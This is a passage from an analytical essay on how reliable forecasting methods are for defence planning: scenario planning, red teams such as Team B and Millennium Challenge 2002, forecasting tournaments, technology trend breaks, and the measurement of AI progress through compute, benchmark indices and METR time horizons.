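The best-known test of the first claim comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgement. Over 15 years ending in 2003, according to Danzig, Tetlock put more than 27,000 questions about elections, coups, treaties and economic growth to 284 experts, and found few signs that expertise made their forecasts better. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock also describes experiments in which experts judged the possible futures of Canada and Japan. Those who worked through detailed scenarios of how each future might come about found more and more of the futures believable, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. Open-minded experts had forecast best in the main study, but in these experiments they were the most easily misled.

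Suppose an analyst gives an 80% chance that an opponent's missile force will keep growing for ten years and a 20% chance that it will stop. Asked by a colleague how it might stop, the analyst thinks of a budget crisis, an arms treaty, a change of leader and a better weapon. Each seems to deserve 10–15%, and together they come to 50%. The analyst still thinks continued growth is 80% likely, so the total is 130%. Scaling everything down to 100% leaves a 38% chance of a stop, nearly double the first figure, although the analyst has learned nothing new about the opponent. The higher figure may still be more accurate if the analyst had been too sure of the trend and had forgotten about treaties and budgets. Whether it is depends on how often such trends stop, which the analyst can't learn by inventing more scenarios.

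Other experiments look more favourable to scenarios. Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2019), in *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, cite two studies in which training in scenario methods made people's forecasts of world events more accurate. But the trainers also taught them to make the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to 1 and to avoid predicting too much change. Both lessons correct the mistake Tetlock's experts made, so the improvement can't all be credited to scenario writing.

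Wicke and colleagues also cite evidence that scenarios can distort forecasts. An outcome seems more likely to people once they have imagined it in detail, which is a reason for caution with narratives such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 story of how AI might surpass human researchers. Adding a second scenario can make people overcorrect.

In their own study, Wicke and colleagues asked 40 Turkish students in December 2015 to write scenarios of what would follow within six months if Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering. Turkey made such a decision a few weeks later, so the researchers could check any forecasts the scenarios contained. They rated more than half of the scenarios as high in quality, but on average only 45% of the forecasts came true. They counted a forecast as wrong if they found no reliable report that it had happened, so the true share may be higher. The study had no comparison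 group that forecast without writing scenarios, so it can't show whether the scenarios helped.

Some advocates reply that scenarios are supposed to widen people's view of the future, and that planners should ask whether a future is plausible instead of how probable it is. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, using a standard step of the method in which planners choose two extreme outcomes for each uncertain factor. Their participants considered either further waves of coronavirus in Britain or the British housing market. Some were asked for extreme values that were still "probable", some for extreme but "plausible" values, and some for "surprising" ones. The "plausible" values were no more extreme than the "probable" ones, but the "surprising" values were.

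So a group that writes four "plausible" futures may stay about as close to the trend as a group that just makes a forecast. The remedy is to change one word, but the experimenters measured how widely the estimates spread, and a wide range can still miss what happens.

### Scenarios and preparation

The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) tells the US Army that scenario planning improves decisions and has been "proven to reduce multiple types of biases". Its list of benefits includes greater confidence among decision-makers and less overconfidence. Both can be true if the people who gained confidence were those who had too little, but someone would have to show that.

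The Academies rely on Meissner and Wulf's *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013) for evidence that scenario planning improves decisions. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented differently, for example as a loss instead of a gain. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just finished an elaborate exercise may well feel that they decided well. *Effects of scenarios on decisionmaking quality in early design* reports a similar test with engineers and students, who also answered a questionnaire about decision quality. Scenarios improved six of the seven practices the questionnaire covered, but only slightly.

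The Academies cite *Assessing the influence of individual creativity* (Curnin, Brooks and Brooks, 2022) for the claims about creativity and confidence. That study concerns what affects the quality of scenario planning, including how creative the participants are and whether they use structured techniques. The same team later developed a method for rating scenarios, *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* (Curnin, Brooks and Brooks, 2025), and checked that different raters gave similar scores. This is useful groundwork, but planners also need to know whether people with good scenarios make better decisions than people with none.

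Evidence on whether scenarios reduce overconfidence is contradictory. Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, which meant they had become less sure of their estimates. He explained this by the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story to be likelier than one of its parts alone. In 1996, however, Kuhn and Sniezek found that scenarios made psychology students more confident in their long-range forecasts. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, could not reproduce Schoemaker's result in a similar experiment, though he disputes their account of the evidence. Derbyshire and colleagues also point out that scenario planning has at least 23 variants and that experiments on any of them are extremely rare.

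*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) provides the best evidence from practitioners. In three workshops at American transport agencies, company executives and government planners judged real proposals for roads, railways and ports over a 30-year horizon. Each expert answered a questionnaire, then spent the morning in a group that worked through one scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon everyone saw all the scenarios and compared the votes.

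In the workshop that measured confidence most finely, the experts changed about 70% of their judgements, but their average confidence went only from 81.1% to 81.4%. A single scenario had a clearer effect on which way experts changed their minds. When they changed their minds about an investment, they became more favourable 63% of the time if it had done well in their group's scenario, and less favourable 69% of the time if it had done badly. An organiser who hands out only one scenario can therefore steer the experts, perhaps without meaning to. Scenarios had the least effect on people who were already certain, who changed only about 37% of their judgements.

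In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting aside money for later decisions (the most flexible).

| Choice | Before scenarios | After scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible option | 65% | 50% |
| Second most flexible option | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible option | 7% | 11% |

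Scenario planners hope for this sort of change, since a flexible plan copes better with surprises. But the workshops had no control group, so a day's discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The questionnaire also stated which options were more flexible, which could have hinted at the desired answer. And nobody yet knows whether the more flexible investments turned out better.

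Danzig approves of planning across several scenarios but argues that it will not prevent predictive failure. From the 1960s the Pentagon measured most of its spending against a single scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and assumed that forces able to handle that could handle anything smaller. It later adopted a range of scenarios, which was an improvement. But any small set is arbitrary, as RAND's analysts admitted, and the future may fall outside it. American planners in 1990 did not anticipate the break-up of the Soviet Union, Japan's long stagnation or the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. RAND's analysts responded by having computers generate thousands or even millions of scenarios. Danzig thinks such exercises are good for testing strategies, but that somebody still has to come up with them.

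The third workshop's result is the strongest reply to Danzig. If scenarios make planners keep their options open, they can help even when none of the scenarios comes true, but a planner who only prepares for the four futures described doesn't get this benefit.

### Team B

No one seems to have graded red teams' conclusions as a set, so the evidence on them is mostly well-known cases, but there are experiments on related methods. In one published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking in a group than someone told to play devil's advocate.

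Team B was made up of sincere dissenters. By the mid-1970s Wohlstetter had shown how badly American officials underestimated the Soviet build-up of the 1960s. A presidential advisory board of outsiders wanted a rival group to examine the CIA's evidence. William Colby, the agency's director, refused in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed the next year. Three panels then examined the same classified material that the regular analysts were using for the 1976 estimate of Soviet strategic forces, to see whether it supported a more threatening interpretation. One panel studied missile accuracy, another air defence, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, Soviet objectives.

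Pipes's panel argued that the regular analysts had counted Soviet weapons but misunderstood their purpose, because they assumed that Soviet leaders thought about deterrence as Americans did. It concluded that the Soviet Union wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The panel also discussed whether the Soviet Union could find American submarines by some means other than sound. It had no evidence that such a system was in service, but it found the absence of one hard to understand and suggested that one might be. Analysts who estimated the missile gap had likewise refused to treat a lack of evidence as reassuring.

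The panel's criticism of the analysts was partly right, since a similar mistake about Soviet thinking had helped cause the underestimates of the 1960s. But its own forecasts were poor. According to Anne Cahn, who wrote a history of the episode, the Soviet Union had 235 Backfires in 1984, fewer than half the number forecast. No one ever found a working system of the kind the panel suspected. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976, the year Team B reported. Researchers who interviewed former Soviet officials for the Pentagon after the Cold War concluded that American analysts had tended to exaggerate Soviet aggressiveness.

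Team B probably changed the estimate, and Podvig holds it partly responsible for the agencies' later pessimism. How much it contributed is uncertain, because Bush denied that it had swayed the regular analysts, who were also studying new Soviet missiles at the time. Team B's conclusions leaked to the press within weeks, and several of its members campaigned for higher military spending.

The organisers designed the exercise to find mistakes in only one direction. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised them for choosing members of the objectives panel from one end of the range of opinion. Nobody asked another panel to argue that the Soviet build-up was about to level off, although the Soviet government had already planned for that. A red team can expose a bad assumption without finding the right one to replace it, as Team B did when it replaced one confident theory of Soviet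 intentions with another.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, the US Joint Forces Command ran a war game called Millennium Challenge. It cost about $250 million, involved some 13,500 people, and combined computer simulation with exercises by real troops. The blue side represented American forces. The red side represented an unnamed Persian Gulf power and was led by Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general. The command wanted to test new ideas about using superior information and precise strikes to paralyse an enemy quickly.

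The blue side sent an ultimatum, and Van Riper decided to strike first. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans would have no radio messages to intercept, and used light signals to launch aircraft. He then overwhelmed the simulated fleet's defences with a mass of cruise missiles and followed with small boats, some of them on suicide missions. Accounts differ on whether he sank 16 or 19 ships, but the losses included an aircraft carrier and most of the vessels carrying the landing force, and would have killed thousands of Americans in a real war.

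The controllers refloated the fleet and continued the game. They ordered the red side to switch on its air-defence radars, where American aircraft could destroy them, and forbade it to shoot at the aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up command of the red side when he found that his orders were being overruled. The blue side won, and the command announced that the game had supported its ideas. In its final report, which became public years later, the command acknowledged that the controllers had restricted the red side so much that the outcome was scripted.

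Refloating the ships was reasonable. General Peter Pace, then the second most senior American officer, pointed out that a force killed on the first day would otherwise have sat idle for the other 13 days. Thousands of soldiers had come to practise landings, and the aircraft and ships they needed were available only briefly. But a game can't both guarantee that a landing goes ahead and test whether an enemy could stop it. The command's mistake was to treat the second, scripted run as evidence for its ideas.

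Van Riper's attack did not change the conclusion his side was meant to test, at least at the time. In 2008 General James Mattis, who by then led the same command, told his staff to stop using several of the concepts, partly because he thought they relied on war being more predictable than it is. Van Riper had long made the same criticism.

It is harder to say whether he was right about the fleet. The result of a simulated attack depends on how the programmers model the ships' defences, and one run is little evidence of how often the attack would work. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 didn't test his claim, since Iraq had almost no navy. Ukraine's later success against Russia's Black Sea Fleet supports his general idea that a weak navy can do great harm with cheap weapons, but that success took about two years, while Van Riper's simulated attack was over in minutes.

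### Forecasting tournaments

In both cases, the people who ordered the red team's work also decided what it had shown. A forecasting tournament instead compares forecasts with what happens. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. The organisers wrote questions with clear answers and deadlines, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012, and the teams submitted probabilities that they could update as news came in.

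The organisers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability given to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, a 70% forecast of yes scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens, and a forecaster certain of the wrong answer scores 2. The rule rewards people for stating the probability they believe, because exaggerating worsens their score on average.

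The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers, who made over a million forecasts on about 500 questions. It randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, with or without training, to see what helped. Teams shared information and did better than individuals. The project also put its most accurate 2% of forecasters in elite teams, and they kept their lead in later years. To combine the forecasts, it gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the average further from 50% because each person knew only part of what the group knew.

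In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The sponsors then dropped the other teams.

Trained forecasters scored 6–11% better than untrained ones. In *Better forecasting*, Collins says the training took less than an hour a year and calls it a rare exception, since there is limited evidence that people can be taught to overcome their biases. The gain is modest, but it is based on far more forecasts than any of the experiments on scenarios or Delphi panels.

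These questions usually closed within a year. A planner choosing a tank needs forecasts for 20 years or more, and almost nobody has recorded probabilities that far ahead and later checked them. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a partial exception. It checks forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 against events up to 2022. The forecasts covered whether countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whether borders would change. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Both kinds of event are rare, so the result depends on a few cases. If Iran had built a bomb before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have been larger, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

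### How well officials judge their own certainty

Unlike tournament volunteers, most officials never find out how often they are right. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, collected more than 60,000 probability judgements about world affairs from nearly 2,000 national security officials, who came from more than 40 NATO member and partner countries. In a 2025 article, he found that they were strongly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time. They also tended to believe whatever statement was put to them, much as Tetlock's experts came to believe each scenario they worked through. Two minutes of training, in which Friedman warned officials about these tendencies, noticeably improved their answers.

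David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against events and, unlike Friedman, found that the analysts were well calibrated. When the analysts erred, they tended to be slightly too cautious. The two results are compatible because the conditions differed. The Canadian analysts could choose what to forecast, took time over the work, and wrote about their own subjects for readers who might hold them to account. Friedman's officials gave quick answers to questions he had chosen. Planning a future force probably resembles both situations, since planners take their time but must make assumptions about many subjects they don't know well.

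A defence ministry could test its own planners with a forecasting tournament. Beadle (2016), in *Å forske på Forsvaret i fremtiden*, a study for Norway's defence research institute, proposed one for the country's defence and security community. He wanted it to show planners how they think, and he listed habits it might expose, including overreacting to recent events and judging a new weapon by loyalty to one's own service. The institute later held the tournament over three years. It could grade only short-range forecasts in that time, but planners who learn that the events they call 90% likely tend to happen about 60% of the time can correct for this in longer-range work too.

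## How often technology trends break

A tournament can only score a forecast once its date has passed, which takes decades for the questions that matter most to defence planners. Researchers can test trend extrapolation without that wait by taking an old series of figures, hiding everything after a chosen year, extending the earlier part by a fixed rule and comparing the result with what happened. Doing this for many technologies also gives some idea of how often trends break, which a few well-known cases can't show.

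### The ordinary error of a trend forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran this test on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and beer. They assumed that a cost changes by a constant percentage each year, plus a random shock:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in that logarithm, and is negative if the cost is falling. The shock in year t, nₜ, is drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift.

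In the straight-line model fitted earlier to missile ranges, a bad year is temporary and later figures return to the line. In a random walk, a bad year shifts the figures for every later year too. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest figure and adds the estimated drift for each year ahead. With m years of data, the estimated drift is the total change over those years divided by m.

A forecast τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. The τ future shocks add up, which contributes τσ² to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, with a variance of σ²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies that by τ². Together they give

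variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The square root of this is the typical error:

| Years ahead (τ) | Years of data (m) | τ + τ²/m | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 3.2σ |
| 5 | 20 | 6.25 | 2.5σ |
| 10 | 5 | 30 | 5.5σ |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 3.9σ |

Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a σ of 0.15 for solar panels. Suppose a panel costs $1.00 and a forecaster with five years of data, who happens to estimate the drift correctly, predicts a cost of $0.37 in ten years. The typical error of 5.5σ is 0.82 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 2.3, so the true cost has about a two-in-three chance of being between $0.16 and $0.84.

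When forecasters look further ahead than their data go back (τ > m), most of the error comes from not knowing the slope. AI forecasters with a few years of data are often in this position. They also have to estimate σ from the same few figures. Relative to that estimated σ, the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which doubles it for five years of data but adds only 12% for twenty.

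The test covered 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to momentum, meaning that a good year tends to be followed by another. But they chose the strength of the momentum to match the errors, and their estimates from the cost series suggested a much weaker effect. Trend breaks may account for some of the difference.

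The formula assumes no trend breaks, since μ and σ never change. Some of the 53 series contain clear breaks, so the measured errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their best evidence is that the forecasts improved as they used more years of data, up to 16. If slopes changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

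However, their sample favours steady trends. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster halfway through the record could not have known to leave those out. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it stops just before the oil shock of 1973.

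The formula is also most misleading about breaks in the smoothest trends, because it gives them the narrowest margins of error. Suppose a cost has fallen with a drift of −0.10 for 20 years, and the drift then halves. Ten years later the forecast is wrong by 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. If σ is 0.15, as for solar panels, that is within the typical error of 0.58. If σ is only 0.03, the typical error is 0.12, and the forecast is wrong by more than four times that.

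IBM had 30 years of data when it wrongly expected its growth to continue. Makridakis (1995), in *Forecasting*, recounts that in 1984 its chairman predicted that annual sales would double from $50 billion to $100 billion by 1990. This looked cautious, because extending past growth gave $110 billion. IBM hired more than 100,000 people to prepare, but its sales were only $64 billion in 1994.

### Counting jumps in 38 trends

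AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, investigated how often technologies improve abruptly. It measured each jump by how many years of progress it was ahead of the earlier trend. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that has been rising by two units a year and last stood at 600. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

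The researchers recorded every jump of at least ten years. They also judged whether each one was a clear departure from an established trend, since a point far from a sparse or noisy trend is less surprising. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, reports these results for 38 trends in about 21 areas:

| Kind of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one |
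|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 (53%) |
| 10 years or more, clear departure | 20 | 16 (42%) |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 (39%) |
| 100 years or more, clear departure | 14 | 12 (32%) |

One event can cause jumps in several trends, so the 88 jumps came from 63 events, and the 14 in the last row came from ten. The group's pages agree on the main totals but differ in small ways. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary by one of the lead researchers, gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end, and its numbers of jumps in ship size differ from those on the main page. The group warns that its data probably contain many minor errors.

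Three of the ten events were weapons: the Paris Gun of the First World War, the atomic bomb and the first ICBM. The atomic bomb was the clearest break. Over more than 1,100 years, explosives had gone from about half of TNT's energy per unit of weight to nearly twice as much. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 had about 4,500 times as much as TNT. At the earlier growth rate of about 0.11% a year, that improvement would have taken nearly 7,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds that other plausible ways of drawing the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

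The atomic bomb did not clearly make explosive power cheaper at first. The group estimates that, in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,000 a ton in 1920, while an early atomic bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 with development costs included. These figures are rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Still, a forecaster who tracked cost would have seen little change in 1945, even though explosive power for a given weight showed the largest trend break on record for weapons.

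The size of a jump also depends on the curve the forecaster expected. The SS *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy warships, it was about 400 years early. But the warships had been growing at an accelerating pace, and compared with a curve that allows for this, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

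### What the counts say about the odds

The researchers say their sample of 38 trends is heavily skewed towards large jumps, and they treat the results as a loose upper bound on how often such trends jump. They collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt change by asking on social media, offering a bounty and searching for pictures of graphs with sudden jumps, then pursued those they could find data for. The trends also overlap. Four of the ten largest events came from three closely related measures of how fast people, messages or weapons could cross the Atlantic.

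According to Grace, a trend had a clear jump of 100 or more years' progress about once every thousand years. At that rate, the chance of such a jump in a given trend over a planner's next 20 years is about 2%. The survey found six times as many jumps when it counted all those of more than ten years, clear or not. If the yearly rate is also six times as high, the chance of a jump in this wider group is about 12%. These estimates are crude, and the true modern figures could be higher or lower. Most of the jumps came after 1800, but that may be because older records are thin.

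Even the 12% figure leaves out much of the risk that planners face. In the invented example earlier, the new engine that doubled missile range put it eight years ahead of the trend, which is too small a jump for the survey to include. The survey also includes only upward jumps, so it records a 19-year jump in aircraft speed in 1956 but not the plateau that followed. Slowdowns and plateaus may be more common than jumps, but no one seems to have counted them in a comparable way.

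On a quick inspection, Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the best explosive went from 4,500 times the power of TNT in 1945 to 5 million times by 1960 (Grace, 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*). Grace says the pattern should be checked before anyone relies on it, but if it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should not assume that the old pace will resume.

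AI Impacts (2015) found jumps in 13 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in only two of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job. None of those six had a jump of 100 years or more. The samples are small, but they suggest that a broad measure of performance is safer to extrapolate than a single feature. Chess program ratings, one of the two AI trends in the survey, had no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018.

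A forecaster could have seen some of the jumps coming by watching a second trend, such as range. Aeroplanes were already about as fast as ocean liners in 1903, but could fly only a few hundred feet. Their speed and range then improved step by step, but the record for crossing the ocean jumped by about 350 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first non-stop Atlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. The same thing happened with missiles in 1957. A ballistic missile can only cross an ocean if it flies at thousands of miles an hour, so once rockets had the range, the speed record was bound to jump.

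### A seven-century curve with one bend

Kott's curve for direct-fire weapons, which are aimed at a target in view, tests trends over a much longer period. It tracks a measure that includes projectile energy and each weapon's mass, speed, range, crew and rate of fire. The measure's doubling time fell from about 60 years to about 15 in the 1830s.

Over the 185 years from 1830 to 2015, the old rate gives 3.1 doublings, or growth of about 8.5 times, while the new rate gives 12.3 doublings, or about 5,200 times. A forecaster who extended the old trend would therefore have been too low by a factor of about 600. This error factor doubles every 20 years, so the forecast would already have been half the true value by 1850, within the time it now takes to develop a major weapon.

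Kott nonetheless sees the curve as evidence of regularity, and hopes it may lead to universal laws of how technology evolves. His view has some merit. One formula roughly fits both a medieval bowman and a modern tank, and a single growth rate has fitted rifles, machine guns and armoured vehicles since the 1830s. Extending that rate 30 years ahead from most points since then would probably have given fairly accurate forecasts.

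But the formula fits both periods only because Kott knew where to put the bend. A forecaster in 1830 had more than 500 years of data, which showed a trend growing by little more than 1% a year and no sign of a bend. Even if those data had included a figure for every year since 1300, a 600-fold miss over the next 185 years would have been an ordinary error under Farmer and Lafond's formula only if yearly shocks had been about 40%. By that standard, the bend was a huge trend break.

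A related study of small arms shows how the choice of measure can make a trend look smooth. In *Discovering a Regularity*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) looked for a combination of properties that had changed in a regular way over 800 years, because no obvious measure of performance had. Muzzle energy, for instance, followed no simple trend. A researcher who can choose the properties and their weights can probably find a smooth curve through past data, but that curve may be a poor guide to the future. In the Army Research Laboratory's *Army research uncovers law-like progression of weapons technologies* (2019), Kott urges "a degree of caution" about the direct-fire curve and says nobody should use it as a design guide.

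If the trend in direct-fire weapons has bent once in about 700 years, a 30-year forecast would have about a 4% chance of including a bend. That estimate is based on a single event, so the real risk could easily be several times higher. It also covers only changes in how fast these weapons improve, and a planner may be surprised by something else.

Kott has used the curve to describe weapons of 2050. His examples include powered suits that let soldiers carry machine guns that now need a vehicle or tripod, and 70-ton tanks with guns of up to 155 mm (Defense One, *This Formula Predicts Soldier Firepower in 2050*, 2019). He accepts that an entirely different technology might deliver similar energy. The curve is based on 195 weapons, all of them ground systems (The Dupuy Institute, *Data Used for the ARL Paper*, 2019), so it leaves out the small drones that were doing most of the damage to Russian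 equipment in Ukraine by early 2025.

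## What AI forecasters extrapolate and how well it is measured

Kott's weapons curve covers seven centuries, while the trend that AI forecasters cite most often starts in 2019. AI forecasters mainly extrapolate three quantities: the computing power used to train a model, a combined score from many tests, and the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a set probability, usually 50%.

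### Training compute and combined scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forecasters like it because it depends on money and chips, so they can study what drives the trend as well as the trend itself. But compute is an input, and forecasters still have to link it to what the model can do. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to use that link in a forecast but found too little public information to do so.

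Costa collected data on 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. The strongest models are closed, meaning that their developers keep the trained model to themselves. Of the 27 closed systems in the sample, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had an estimate, but none had a time horizon. Only seven systems had both, none of them from 2026. A line through seven older systems can't show whether extra compute still improves ability as much as it used to, or how much of the gain came from better algorithms and data. Costa chose the systems for this purpose and did not try to list every release, so the proportions describe only the sample.

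Test scores measure ability more directly, but any one test is useful only for a short time, because it cannot distinguish between models that all score 0% or all score 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), produced for the research organisation Epoch AI, addresses this by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Two tests of different difficulty are joined through models that score high on the easier one and low on the harder one. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a newer one scores 95%. On a hard test, the newer model scores 5% and the latest model scores 50%. Converting each score p to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) makes each gain about 2.9, so the latest model is about 5.9 ahead of the old one. Neither test alone could have shown this gap, because the old model would have scored about 0.3% on the hard test and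 the latest about 99.7% on the easy one. This arithmetic assumes that both tests separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply.

The index pays for its long range with a unit that means nothing outside the index, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. A rise of ten points does not translate into any particular piece of work. Epoch AI found that the ECI and several other measures began to rise faster around 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It cautions that the speed-up may be limited to fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train on it easily. In November 2026 the two models at the top of the index still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real work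 tasks, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Its unit is easy to understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the steps for measuring it.

METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that marks an attempt as a pass or a fail. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no usable human time.

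Each model then attempts every task several times. The researchers fit a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of length t:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Finally, they plot the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line.

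Suppose an invented model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 fits exactly, since 1 ÷ (1 + ¼) is 0.8 and 1 ÷ (1 + 4) is 0.2. The 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is half an hour. Suppose also that models released 18 and nine months earlier had 50% horizons of 15 and 50 minutes. The base-2 logarithms of the three 50% horizons, measured in minutes, are 3.91, 5.64 and 6.91. The least-squares line through them rises by three doublings in 18 months, so the doubling time is six months. If extended, the line reaches 40 hours, a working week, about 25 months after the latest release.

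The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task, and models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do everything a professional does in two hours, because the people METR timed came to each task without background knowledge, as a new hire or a freelancer would, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work. The 50% success rate is also an average over very uneven results. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

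### How the trend sped up

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019. The researchers were fairly confident that the true pace lay between one and four doublings a year.

In January 2026 they replaced the set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how they removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Tasks of eight hours or more went from 14 to 31, though people had been timed on only five of them. The researchers then measured 14 models again and fitted new trend lines:

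| Models in the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old results for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated doubling time depends on both the period and the tasks. With the old tasks, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by almost half. Switching to the new tasks cuts it by about another fifth, because older models did worse on them and newer ones did better. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the models themselves had not changed. The researchers think the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. They consider the new set an improvement, but admit that they had no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

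Costa also measured this effect by comparing seven systems that METR had tested on both sets. Each doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a margin of error from 1.02 to 1.39. A forecaster who joined old results for early models to new results for later ones would therefore mistake some of the effect of changing the test for progress. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 systems tested on both sets.

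The software that runs the tests can also change a score. METR switched to new software at the same time, and tested five models on the old tasks with both versions. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Most of these differences are probably noise, but two of the five models did significantly better with the old software.

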